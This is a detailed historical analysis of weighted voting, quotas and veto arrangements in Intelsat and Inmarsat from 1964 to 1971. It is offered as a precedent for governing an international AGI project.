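# Investment-share voting in Intelsat and Inmarsat as a precedent for an international AI consortium

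## What Intelsat and Inmarsat were, and why their voting rules are cited for AI

Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization) and Inmarsat (the International Maritime Satellite Organization) were bodies through which countries jointly owned communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states set up Intelsat in 1964 to carry telephone calls and television between continents. Inmarsat began in 1979 and served ships at sea. On the boards that ran both organisations, a member's vote grew with the share of the capital it had contributed, unlike in the United Nations General Assembly, where every country has one vote. From 1973 Intelsat tied that share to how much each member used the satellites. Both organisations later became private companies. Since 2025 some writers on AI policy have discussed Intelsat as a possible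 model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful cognitive work.

### What the satellites sold

A communications satellite of the 1960s received a radio signal from a ground station, amplified it, and sent it down to another station across an ocean. Its operator sold capacity, mostly as telephone circuits but also for television transmission.

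Telephone capacity across the oceans was scarce. TAT-1, the first transatlantic telephone cable (1956), could carry 36 calls at once and cost $30 million to $50 million, according to *Communications Satellites*, Whalen's short history for NASA. In the mid-1950s, John Pierce of AT&T's Bell Laboratories estimated that a satellite might carry 1,000 calls, and wondered whether one would be worth a billion dollars.

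Accounts differ on how far Early Bird, the first commercial satellite (1965), improved on the undersea cables. Whalen says it had almost ten times their capacity at almost a tenth of the price. Grosselin, in a history of early American satellite policy, says it added 240 circuits to the 317 already running under the Atlantic, an increase of about three quarters. The two accounts are closer if Whalen means a single cable. Grosselin says the satellite cost $7 million, while cable circuits cost an average of $970,000 each. Divided among 240 circuits, $7 million is about $29,000 each, which is more than the $22,000 Grosselin gives but still around 3 per cent of the cable figure.

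The comparison makes satellites look better than they should because it leaves out the ground stations, each of which could cost as much as $10 million at 1960 prices. The choice of orbit mattered politically because it affected the cost of these stations. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky, so continuous service needs dozens of them and large dishes that can track them. A satellite in a 24-hour orbit stays above one spot on the equator, so it can be used with a simpler, cheaper station, which a poor country with little traffic could hope to afford.

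### The case for one shared system

Satellite calls to a country required a ground station there, so nobody could sell them if its government would neither build one nor let someone else build one. Governments also controlled the radio frequencies, which they allocated among themselves at conferences of the International Telecommunication Union, where each country had one vote. Rival systems would have competed for the same frequencies and customers.

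In February 1964, American officials drew up a position paper for talks with the Europeans. The paper, printed in the State Department's document collection *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, lists eight objectives, including "a single global commercial system rather than competing systems". The American government had already promised every interested country the chance to share in the system's ownership, management and use, in a statement on the 1963 frequency conference reproduced by The American Presidency Project.

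Other countries were divided. The historian Hugh Slotten told the University of Otago that European governments resisted because they already had undersea cables from colonial days, while less developed countries saw the benefit of a network independent of those cables. The research organisation Forethought, in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), adds that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, found they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could get.

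Countries could lease channels without joining, as Slotten (2015) notes in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*. Joining gave a country part-ownership and a say in decisions.

### Why the United States did not build it alone

The United States probably could have built a satellite system without sharing decisions with other countries. In the 1964 paper, the State Department observed that no other country had developed and launched communications satellites, and that European countries would need many years to launch a competing system. American officials could also have simply rented channels to the Europeans, which they noted would be easier to negotiate and would keep the most managerial control in American hands. They still offered foreign countries a share of the investment, and with it a share of the decisions.

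The Cold War is part of the explanation. The Soviet Union had bigger rockets and had put the first satellite (1957) and the first man (April 1961) into orbit, while the United States led in the miniature electronics that make a satellite useful. Days after the first manned flight, President Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson for space programmes "in which we could win". According to Grosselin, Johnson's answer combined a long effort to reach the moon with quick results from practical satellites. In his moon speech of May 1961, Kennedy also requested $50 million to speed up communications satellites.

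The audience for this contest was largely the newly independent countries, whose long-distance lines were poor or missing, and often controlled by a European power. In his *Letter to the Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked for a system that would serve nations "on a global basis", with particular attention to the Americas and to newly developing countries. A network imposed by Washington would have made poor propaganda. Forethought treats this concern as a main reason for the multilateral form, and points out that foreign pressure cannot have been the cause, because the United States committed itself to that form before consulting any partner.

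AT&T carried nearly all American overseas calls, and in 1960 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, for permission to launch an experimental satellite. Most of the traffic, and so most of the profit, lay between the United States and Western Europe. Officials feared that AT&T would serve that route and neglect the rest of the world. The head of the government's overseas information agency told Congress that the agency could not afford to broadcast by satellite if AT&T charged anything like its cable prices. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes the resulting law as "aimed squarely at AT&T", which the administration expected to squeeze out competitors. Forethought judges that AT&T's medium-altitude network, had it not been blocked, would probably have been the fastest way to an international service, though not to a global one.

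Siddiqi (2025), in a review of Hugh R. Slotten's *Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, calls the talk of serving all countries, including poorer ones, "lip service" and notes that few countries outside Western Europe were invited to the 1964 negotiations. The diplomatic papers give some support to this reading. The State Department's list of objectives ranked a system that would "reflect US political and technological leadership" second, two places above service to less developed countries. When the Soviet Union finally agreed to discuss a joint system, the department's legal adviser recommended waiting until June 1964, by which time "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". Worldwide coverage was still achieved in 1969. The Americans could offer service to everyone and keep control as long as votes depended on money and telephone traffic, because poor countries had little of either.

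### The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 and COMSAT

Kennedy's officials first had to settle who would own the American part. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, recalled in an interview kept by COMSAT History that he gathered people from ten agencies in the summer of 1961 to work on the question. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought this would be quicker. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could do the negotiating abroad, and the Justice Department wanted public ownership because it feared a monopoly.

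The result was a private company under public supervision. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1962), Kennedy called the system "by nature a government-created monopoly" and argued that a few existing telephone companies therefore had no right to own all of it. Under his bill, the public would have held the voting shares, and the carriers (the companies that sell telephone and telegraph service) would have held a separate class of non-voting shares.

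The U.S. *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorised a for-profit corporation that "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". This became the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. The Act reserved half of COMSAT's shares, with voting rights, for carriers that the FCC approved. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not take over the board however much stock it bought. The President could supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments, and NASA would launch its satellites at COMSAT's expense.

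Under the Act, half of COMSAT's shares belonged to the carriers, and foreign holders could own at most a fifth of the rest. Some later summaries misstate who owned the carriers' half. Grosselin assigns it to foreign partners, and an encyclopedia article, *Communications Satellite Industry*, assigns it to satellite manufacturers. Because of the limit on foreign holdings, foreign governments could not buy control of COMSAT. They could have a real stake only in some other body, which Congress had allowed for by letting COMSAT own and run the satellites itself or "in conjunction with foreign governments or business entities".

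COMSAT was formed in February 1963 and raised $200 million from investors. By August 1964 it had 130,000 stockholders, as Johnson (1964) told its directors in *Remarks to Members of the Communications Satellite Corporation Board*. That month it became both the American member of Intelsat and its manager, two roles that sometimes conflicted.

### The terms of the treaties

Under Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), a Party is a state that has joined, and a Signatory is the body that signs a second document, the Operating Agreement, and then invests and votes. A state could be its own Signatory or name a public or private telecommunications entity instead. The United States was a Party, and COMSAT was its Signatory. Secretary of State William Rogers and COMSAT's president, Joseph Charyk, both signed for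 the American side on 20 August 1971, a scene pictured in COMSAT History's *Live via Satellite*.

Intelsat's space segment, meaning the satellites and the ground equipment that tracked and controlled them, was common property. The stations that sent and received calls were owned separately.

Intelsat linked votes to use through three measures: utilization, investment share and voting participation. Suppose, for example, that all the Signatories together owe Intelsat $100 million for a year's service, and one country's telephone company owes $10 million of it. The company's utilization, its use of the space segment as measured by those charges, is 10 per cent. Its investment share is therefore also 10 per cent, so it owns a tenth of the organisation and must contribute $5 million if Intelsat needs $50 million for new satellites. Its voting participation, the weight of its vote on Intelsat's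 decision-making Board of Governors, is 10 per cent if all its traffic is international. If a fifth of its use is ordinary domestic service, which doesn't count towards votes, its voting participation falls to 8 per cent but its investment share stays at 10 per cent.

Only the Board weighted its votes in this way. In the Assembly of Parties each state had one vote, and in the Meeting of Signatories each Signatory had one. (A table in Forethought's 2025 report shows the Meeting of Signatories voting by usage; the treaty text is plain that it did not.)

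Inmarsat's founding treaty, the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976), defines Party and Signatory in almost the same words as Intelsat's. Inmarsat had a narrower purpose, which was to improve distress, safety and business communications for ships and, after an amendment in 1985, aircraft. It could lease satellites as well as own them. Its Council was the counterpart to Intelsat's Board of Governors.

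### From the Act to privatisation

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 1962 | Kennedy signs the Communications Satellite Act |
| February 1963 | COMSAT is formed |
| August 1964 | Governments sign the interim agreements that create Intelsat |
| April 1965 | Launch of Early Bird |
| February 1969 | Negotiations open on a permanent treaty |
| July 1969 | Intelsat reaches global coverage, days before the first moon landing |
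| August 1971 | The definitive agreements open for signature |
| February 1973 | The definitive agreements enter into force |
| July 1979 | Inmarsat's Convention enters into force |
| 1988 | The first fibre-optic cable crosses the Atlantic and ends the satellites' price advantage |
| 1999 | Inmarsat becomes a private company |
| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company |

### What AI writers want from the case

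Communications satellites were a strategically important business that several governments owned together. People usually compare an international AI project to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought argues that neither is a close match for AGI, whose main uses are likely to be commercial.

In September 2026, more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, signed a call for stronger controls on the most capable AI models and proposed exploring an international body that could set standards and verify compliance. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, doubts that AI needs a central institution and would rather connect many separate ones. The proposed body would also do much less than Intelsat, which owned and ran its satellites.

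Intelsat is a useful precedent for AI because it shows how a dominant country can share control of a strategic technology and still find the arrangement worth joining. In early 1964 American officials believed that their bargaining power might be at its peak, because only the United States had the rockets and satellite technology. Within months they had accepted a body in which other countries had votes, though the United States began with a majority. The United States needed ground stations on foreign soil, frequencies that other countries had to concede, and a political success that it could not achieve alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes offering the United States a similar bargain over AGI.

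## Fixed quotas and an American veto, 1964 to 1972

Intelsat began on 20 August 1964, when eleven governments signed a short agreement in Washington. Eight more founding countries followed within six months. The bodies that would provide the money, such as COMSAT and the British Postmaster General, signed a separate Special Agreement on payments and contracts. The British government printed both in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). They were meant to last only until a permanent treaty replaced them, which happened in February 1973, and the United States had more than half of the votes throughout.

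### One percentage for cost, ownership and votes

An annex to the Special Agreement lists a percentage, called a quota, for each signatory. A signatory paid that percentage of the cost of the satellites, owned that percentage of them, and had that many votes out of 100 on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which ran the system with COMSAT as its manager. The governments estimated the cost at $200 million, so COMSAT, with a quota of 61 percent, owed $122 million and had 61 votes. Vatican City, with a quota of 0.05 percent, owed $100,000 and had 0.05 votes.

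The table gives the quotas from the annex and what they would fall to if later members took the largest share the agreement allowed.

| Member | Quota in August 1964 | Quota if newcomers hold 17 per cent | Share of the $200 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0 | 50.63 | $122.0 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 6.97 | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1 | 5.06 | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.06 | $12.2 million |
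| Canada | 3.75 | 3.11 | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75 | 2.28 | $5.5 million |
| Italy | 2.2 | 1.83 | $4.4 million |
| Japan | 2.0 | 1.66 | $4.0 million |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | 1.66 | $4.0 million |
| Ten smaller European members | 5.7 | 4.73 | $11.4 million |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 | |

A seat on the committee required a quota of at least 1.5 points. Nine founders qualified on their own. The other ten could get a seat only by pooling their quotas with other signatories. Together they had 5.7 points, enough for at most three seats without help from a larger country. A small signatory that joined no group had no vote on the committee.

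The quota was also an investment. Users paid a charge for each unit of satellite capacity, and part of that charge repaid the signatories' capital with a return. The signatories received this part in proportion to their quotas, regardless of how much they used the satellites. If this part came to $10 million in a year, Britain received $840,000. Quotas also guided the award of contracts: when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, the committee and COMSAT were supposed to spread the work among member countries roughly in line with their quotas.

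### Where the percentages came from

Neither agreement contains a formula for the quotas. Stephen Doyle, a Washington lawyer, wrote soon after the signing in *International Satellite Communications and the Law* that each country's contribution depended on how much it expected to use the system, but he gave no calculation. According to Forethought, the negotiators estimated future use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres. Including domestic calls raised the American figure, because calls between the mainland and Hawaii, Guam or Puerto Rico were long-distance domestic calls.

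Suppose the United States accounted for 50 of every 100 units of international traffic. Counting another 25 units of long-distance American domestic traffic would raise its share to 75 of 125 units, or 60 per cent. It is unclear how many percentage points the actual rule added. The rule had some justification, since a call from California to Hawaii crosses an ocean and could go by satellite as easily as a call to Japan. But few of the other founders had distant territories with so much telephone traffic.

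Voting in this period was "based on usage", as Forethought describes it, only in the sense that quotas were based on forecast usage. Once a quota was in the annex, it didn't change with actual traffic. A telephone administration whose satellite calls doubled paid twice the charges and had the same vote as before. Quotas changed when a country joined or left, and could also change if the system cost more than $200 million. No signatory had to pay its part of the excess, and those that paid more than their part gained quota at the expense of those that didn't.

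### The 17 per cent ceiling

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join. When new members joined, every existing quota shrank by the same proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17 per cent. If newcomers took the full 17 per cent at once, each founder would keep 83 per cent of its quota, and the United States would fall from 61 per cent to 50.63 per cent.

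The annex gives the American starting share as 61.0 per cent, and Doyle also gives 61 per cent. Forethought's figure of 60.1 must be wrong, probably because two digits were swapped. It is also inconsistent with Forethought's own report that the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, since 60.1 × 0.83 is only 49.9. The difference of less than one point matters because a starting share of 61.0 per cent guaranteed that the Americans would keep their majority, while 60.1 would not have.

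However the newcomers divided their 17 per cent, the American share could not fall below 50.63 per cent, and in practice the floor was slightly higher because they joined one after another. The 17 per cent ceiling applied to their "original" quotas, meaning what each received on entry, and those quotas then shrank along with everyone else's as more countries joined. If one group of countries joined with 10 per cent and another later joined with 7, the American share would be 61 × 0.90 × 0.93, or 51.06 per cent.

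By the deadline of 20 February 1965, 26 governments from outside the founding group had signed the interim agreement, 23 of them in the last nine days, according to the signature dates in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1966). They included India, Brazil, Algeria, Indonesia and Ethiopia. After the deadline, a country could still accede on financial terms that the committee set. The Philippines did so in November 1966, according to the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964). By the time of the talks on a permanent treaty, there were about 69 members, according to an interview in the COMSAT History Project. That would leave about 50 newcomers sharing at most 17 votes, or roughly a third of a vote each.

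Judged by the traffic of the day, 17 per cent was not obviously unfair to later participants. Doyle, relying on a COMSAT report, put the early participants' share of the world's international communications traffic at more than 80 per cent, so everyone else had less than 20. If the 17 per cent share was unfair, it was because it made no allowance for growth. A developing country that built its first ground station and began to route its calls by satellite would see its traffic rise quickly, but it had no prospect of more votes until a new treaty.

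### What the United States could not decide alone

The committee was supposed to try for unanimity. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough, and the United States had a majority on its own.

Fourteen listed matters needed more. On these, the members in favour had to have at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had by itself. With the United States at 61, that meant 73.5 votes. The list covered most of what the committee existed to decide:

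- the type of satellite system
- budgets, launches, and contracts worth more than $500,000
- the price of using the satellites, and standards for ground stations
- the quotas and entry terms of new members, and the terms on which members left
- calls for extra money, and adjustments to the accounts
- the committee's own rules, proposed amendments to the Special Agreement, and COMSAT's pay as manager.

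An amendment also needed the approval of two thirds of the signatories, with each counted equally. This was one of the few matters on which Norway's approval counted as much as that of the United States.

The United States had a veto over the listed matters, though no clause explicitly granted one, because all the other founders together had 39 votes and needed 73.5 to carry such a matter without it. The veto would have survived even if the United States had lost its majority. If the United States has v votes, the others have 100 − v, and they can carry a listed matter against it only if 100 − v is at least v + 12.5, which requires v to be 43.75 or less. The 17 per cent ceiling therefore mattered most for ordinary questions, on which the United States could win alone only with more than half of the votes.

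To carry a listed matter, the Americans needed 12.5 votes from their allies, and no single country had that many. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, and Britain, France or West Germany could each supply the other 4. Without the three non-European allies, Britain and France together had enough votes, with 14.5, but France and West Germany fell short, with 12.2.

If the committee was still deadlocked 60 days after a proposal, the margin on some matters fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. Forethought lists these matters as decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, but the treaty applied the lower margin only to the first satellite, planned for 1965, and the initial global system, planned for late 1967. Any later improvement still needed 12.5. The Americans had obtained a way round European delay only for the project they were in a hurry to finish.

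The margin of 8.5 is exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on bringing these three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. Britain, the largest ally, had 8.4, a tenth of a vote too few to supply the margin alone. At least some of the negotiators very likely noticed this, though the agreement gives no reasons for its numbers.

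To block a listed proposal that the United States supported, opponents needed more than 26.5 votes, which left the Americans fewer than the 12.5 additional votes they required. The European founders held 30.5 votes and could block such a proposal, but only if they stayed together. The five largest held 24.8 and needed some of the smaller ones. Where the lower margin applied after 60 days, opponents needed more than 30.5 votes, so the European founders fell just short. A united Europe could therefore delay the first global system by two months but could not block it alone.

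A boycott would not have helped either. The committee could meet only if the members present together had at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member, the United States. The United States could not meet this quorum alone, but it could with Canada, Australia and Japan.

### How new members weakened Europe's hand

On the listed matters, the Europeans lost influence even as the American share fell. The margins of 12.5 and 8.5 were fixed numbers of votes, while the number of votes outside American hands grew from 39 to as many as 49.4. The United States could therefore seek the same number of votes from a larger pool. Meanwhile, Europe's own share was shrinking in the same proportion as America's.

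| | August 1964 | Newcomers at 17 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American votes | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| All other votes | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| European founders' votes | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Votes of Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Votes needed to block when the margin is 12.5 | more than 26.5 | more than 36.9 |
| Votes needed to block when the margin is 8.5 | more than 30.5 | more than 40.9 |

The Europeans lost their joint blocking power early. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they and the three non-European allies together had the 12.5 votes needed to carry any listed matter with the United States, even if all of Europe opposed it. At the full 17 per cent, the newcomers could supply those votes alone. Forethought's statement that the 12.5 rule made some European votes necessary is correct for the founding membership, but not for the period soon afterwards.

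This calculation shows only what was possible. In practice, newcomers with tiny quotas had votes on the committee only if they formed groups large enough for a seat, and the newly independent countries among them would not always agree with the United States. At full dilution, the three non-European allies had only 7.1 votes, so they could no longer supply even the 8.5-vote margin by themselves.

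Forethought reports that the committee took most of its decisions unanimously but doesn't count the exceptions, so it is harder to establish how often the committee resorted to a vote. The agreement required the committee to seek unanimity, which partly explains the pattern. The weights could still have mattered, because a member that expected to lose a vote had a good reason to settle for what it could get and join the consensus. The Americans had the same reason whenever they lacked the 12.5 votes they needed from other members. The record of unanimous decisions doesn't show which side gave way.

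### Why Europe signed

The Europeans could not build a rival system, but they had some bargaining power. William Gilbert Carter, who worked on the negotiations for the State Department, said two decades later that the system would have made no economic sense without broad agreement with the Europeans, because so many American calls were to or from Europe (Seavey, 1985, *Interview with William Gilbert Carter*).

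COMSAT's money hid this weakness. The company's $200 million share issue was enough to pay for the whole system, and Carter described its size as largely a negotiating ploy. It let the Americans tell the British that they did not need British money. Under the final terms COMSAT owed only $122 million of the estimated cost, and Carter recalled that the company had plenty of cash for years.

The Europeans protected themselves by negotiating as a bloc, with the Italian diplomat Egidio Ortona as their spokesman. Carter thought this wise, and said they had seen that the Americans would pick them off one by one in separate talks. Most of all, they wanted a chance to renegotiate later, which Carter attributed to "fear of perpetual domination by US technology". Their industries were behind in 1964 but hoped to catch up, and the Europeans were beginning to think about a launcher of their own. An interim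 agreement let them join immediately and bargain again when they were stronger.

The Americans conceded this because competition with the Soviet Union had put both them and COMSAT in a hurry. COMSAT also seems to have thought that if it ran the system well in the early years, it would keep a leading role afterwards. Forethought's account and Carter's agree on the main point, which is that American negotiators expected to get control in the short term in exchange for promises about the long term, and tried to make the short term as long as possible.

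Carter was an American negotiator describing European motives from memory, and by 1985 he was working for Intelsat, so his account of those motives is not conclusive. His account of one European request is perhaps more reliable because it is less flattering to the American side. The Europeans had asked for a regular meeting, similar to a shareholders' meeting, at which each country would have one voice. COMSAT's head, Leo Welch, refused. Carter came to believe that such a meeting, even without real powers, would have eased some of the pressure on the later renegotiation.

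The Europeans did get a timetable. Within a year of the first global system starting operation, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest, the committee had to send every member government its recommendations for a permanent arrangement. Its report had to be "fully representative of all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the governments would try to have a permanent treaty in force by 1 January 1970. That treaty had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the money already invested, and give all its parties a chance to contribute to general policy.

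None of this guaranteed a smaller American vote. The committee could recommend making the interim arrangements permanent. The interim agreement also had no expiry date and stayed in force until something replaced it, so the American majority would continue if the talks stalled. The United States could therefore negotiate, as promised, from a comfortable position.

The committee reported on schedule in December 1968, and the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *List of Documents* (1969) shows that the first session opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, came into force three years later than planned. It first had to be accepted by two thirds of the interim members, who together had to hold at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half of the quotas,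 so the other members could not have replaced the interim agreement without its consent.

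## Renegotiating American control, 1969 to 1971

The United States entered the talks on a permanent treaty with a majority of Intelsat's votes and a veto over its main decisions, and it lost both. The text that governments approved in May 1971 capped each member at 40 per cent of the votes on the new Board of Governors and prevented any three members from blocking the rest. COMSAT, however, continued to run the satellites for another six years.

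Before the first conference opened, American officials already expected to lose the veto. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968) records their reasoning in a set of State Department papers that William Miller, S. E. Doyle and others drafted between October and December of that year. The papers are frank because the officials wrote them for their own side. They are better evidence of what Washington was ready to give up than of why it settled on particular terms more than two years later.

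### Three conferences

In their report of December 1968, the interim committee's members unanimously recommended an assembly, a governing body and a management body, as Switzerland's delegate recalled in a statement to the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Committee I* (1969). They did not settle how much power each body should have. The State Department had predicted in October that the committee would leave the hardest questions open, partly because people like to postpone confrontations and partly because members thought the committee was the wrong place for such decisions.

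The first conference ran in Washington from 24 February to 21 March 1969. About 400 delegates came from 63 of the 68 member countries, along with 28 outside observers, according to COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969). The United States had proposed rules that gave each government one vote and required a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. Its officials did not ask for weighted votes because they thought their partners would take this as proof that the Americans meant to dominate Intelsat.

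The European states negotiated together through the European Conference on Satellite Communications, known by its French initials, CETS. They wanted decisions by consensus, at least in the early rounds. Consensus would have protected them, since the bloc had only eighteen members and blocking a two-thirds majority took 22 of the 63 delegations. Being outvoted at the conference would have harmed the Americans less, because the interim arrangements would in practice continue until they accepted a replacement.

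The delegates went home without a treaty. At the second conference, in early 1970, Japan and Australia jointly proposed a compromise, and the conference set up an Intersessional Working Group to continue the work between full meetings. COMSAT (1970) announced that this group would hold its second meeting on 8 September. Intelsat had 76 members by then.

Japan and Australia were well placed to mediate. They had been Washington's counterweight to Europe in 1964, but by 1968 both disagreed with Washington about how to run Intelsat. Each wanted an international secretariat to handle administration while a single body, presumably COMSAT, handled the technical side. Australia also wanted a conference of governments separate from the assembly of investing bodies. The final treaty had both features. Its exact numbers are harder to trace to either the Japanese and Australian package or the working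 group, but its structure closely resembles what the two countries had wanted since 1968.

A third conference approved the text in May 1971. President Nixon thanked the delegates at their final session (*Remarks to the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium Plenipotentiary Conference*). By the end of 1972, 54 countries had approved the treaty, according to COMSAT's tenth-anniversary history.

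### Votes on the board

The United States had offered to give up its majority as early as October 1967. It proposed that each member's investment, and with it its votes, should be based on its actual use of the satellites, that no member should have more than 50 per cent of the votes, and that important decisions should need a two-thirds vote.

The offer of a 50 per cent ceiling was less generous than it looks. New members had already cut Britain's quota from 8.4 per cent to 7.32, and a proportional cut would have reduced the American quota from 61 per cent to about 53. The ceiling would have lowered it by only about three more points. The Americans would also have kept their veto, because any member with more than a third of the votes could block a two-thirds majority, and officials expected the American share to stay above a third for at least three to five years.

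The Europeans objected to this, and in October 1968 they proposed that the gap in votes between the largest and smallest investors be narrower than the gap in their investment. They also insisted that "in no case should one country or a combination of two or three" of the largest investors be able to block a decision or force one through.

American officials disagreed about how hard to fight for a veto. Some argued that the veto was a fair consequence of American leadership and investment. Others thought it would alienate the Europeans and Latin Americans and put off the Soviet bloc. The State Department paper of November 1968 concluded that, whatever the merits, a permanent treaty with an American veto was "not obtainable".

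The United States could give up its veto in two ways. It could accept a smaller vote, or it could keep its vote and accept a rule that any one, two or three members could not block a decision by themselves. Officials much preferred the second, which would not weaken the United States when it wanted something passed. They hoped to limit the rule to two members. They reasoned that this would do little harm, because the United States could almost certainly find two others unwilling to overrule it on anything important.

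The final treaty did both. The table compares the proposals by the fewest members that could block a major decision.

| Rule | Ceiling on one member's vote | Fewest members able to block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim agreement, 1964 | None | 1 |
| American proposal, October 1967 | 50 per cent | 1 |
| European demand, October 1968 | No figure, but less than in proportion to investment | 4 |
| American fallback, November 1968 | No further cut | 3 |
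| Treaty, 1971 | 40 per cent | 4 |

A proposal could pass with two thirds of the weighted votes if at least four Governors supported it, which stopped three large members from forcing a decision through. Under this rule alone, the 40 per cent ceiling would have left the veto in place, since a member with more than a third of the votes could block a proposal. The veto ended because a proposal could also pass with the support of all but three of the Governors, however few votes they had, so even three large members together could not block it.

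The Europeans therefore got almost exactly the blocking rule they had asked for in 1968, and the United States conceded one country more than its preferred fallback. The United States lost less in practice than this suggests, because if it cast its full 40 per cent, the others had only 60 and could not reach two thirds. They could overrule it only by head count, which would take 17 Governors on a board of 20. To block a proposal, the United States needed three allies, one more than its officials had been content to need.

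### Seats for small countries

Tying votes to use did not help countries that made few international calls. Kuwait told the 1969 conference that under this principle fewer than ten countries would control more than two thirds of the shares and would "govern the policies of INTELSAT" (INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference, *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, 1969). The complaint was sound, but it applied at least as well to the interim rules, under which the United States, Britain, France and West Germany together held about 71 per cent of the quotas by 1968.

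Many small countries wanted to invest more than their traffic justified, because investment brought votes. Since early 1966 the committee had admitted small new members with a 0.05 per cent investment share, regardless of their expected use. The United States first proposed a minimum share of 0.025 per cent for the permanent treaty, then doubled it to match. At the conference, Kuwait and others failed to end the link between use and votes, but the treaty kept the 0.05 per cent minimum.

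The United States found seats easier to concede. Under the interim rule, thirteen Arab countries had pooled their investment shares to reach the 1.5 per cent required for a seat. In June 1968 the United States proposed that any five members could share a seat, regardless of how much they had invested. American officials saw little risk in this because the shared representative's votes would still depend on the five countries' combined investment. The treaty adopted a version of the proposal that limited the number of these seats and required the five members to come from the same region.

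The concession became more valuable after the United States offered it, because a later treaty rule allowed a decision to pass if all but three Governors supported it, whatever their investment shares. Five countries at the minimum share held 0.25 per cent of the investment between them, but under this rule their joint Governor counted as much as the American one.

### An assembly with one vote per state

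COMSAT had refused the Europeans a general meeting in 1964, but by 1967 the United States was proposing a weak annual assembly. The assembly would review reports, comment on operations and approve or reject any change of manager that the governing body recommended. Its decisions would need the support of a majority of members who together held two thirds of the investment.

Other governments wanted the assembly of states to do more. The CETS countries proposed making it "the supreme organ of the organization", with power to set broad policy. Canada wanted it to appoint the members of the governing body every two years, choose the manager and approve quotas. Britain would have let it elect some members of the governing body and authorise spending above a set limit.

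State Department officials were willing to give the assembly almost anything that would raise its prestige, as long as the governing body kept the basic decisions. They accepted that an assembly without much power would have to give each nation one vote. If it made more significant decisions, they wanted those to require a weighted majority as well.

The treaty divided the assembly into an Assembly of Parties for governments and a Meeting of Signatories for the bodies that invested. The United States gave up weighted voting in both. The treaty calls the Assembly of Parties the "principal organ" of Intelsat, which was the title the Europeans wanted, or close to it. But the Americans won on substance, because the Assembly could mostly only make recommendations on general policy, and the Board kept control of satellites, contracts and charges.

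### COMSAT as manager

COMSAT's double role, as American member and as manager, caused more resentment than its performance did. Nearly all the governments that had submitted proposals accepted that only COMSAT could do the technical work, according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. The CETS paper proposed that international civil servants gradually take over all of the manager's work, but American officials had reliable information that Britain, Italy, Spain and Belgium did not feel bound by the proposal. Developing countries showed little interest in the question.

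The American opening position was that the treaty should name COMSAT as manager but allow its replacement if the governing body and the assembly both agreed. Officials thought they could not hand technical operations to an international staff, because the United States was coming to depend on the satellites. They also pointed out that the Europeans were unhappy with the management of their own joint rocket and space-research organisations.

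In December 1968, the officials outlined a compromise between these positions, in which an international secretariat would take over some of the administration and COMSAT would keep the technical and operational work under contract. This was close to what Japan and Australia wanted and to what the treaty provided. According to the treaty text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, a Secretary General would head the new staff, and COMSAT would be the "management services contractor" until the end of the sixth year after the treaty came into force. COMSAT (1974) announced that its contract would run to 11 February 1979.

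COMSAT lost its open-ended position as manager, but the Europeans accepted it in that role for six more years. In 1968 the State Department had advised that if the United States surrendered its veto, it should try to get something like an assurance that COMSAT would stay as manager "for a designated period of years". The United States got that assurance, but this doesn't prove that negotiators traded the veto for it, since most members wanted COMSAT's technical help anyway.

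The Europeans also won a separate legal existence for Intelsat, which until then had been a joint venture that made contracts through COMSAT. American officials had hoped to avoid this, partly because it might force them to submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. They also noticed that losing the veto meant the board could approve a satellite programme that the FCC refused to authorise, in which case it was unclear whether COMSAT could legally take part.

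### Regional satellites

Europe's wish to launch its own satellites threatened Intelsat's revenue as well as American control. The CETS countries wanted the right to set up separate systems for "a geographically compact group of countries" with cultural or economic ties. They would consult Intelsat's governing body first, but it could only make recommendations. France wanted a wider definition and had earlier proposed replacing the single system with a federation of regional ones.

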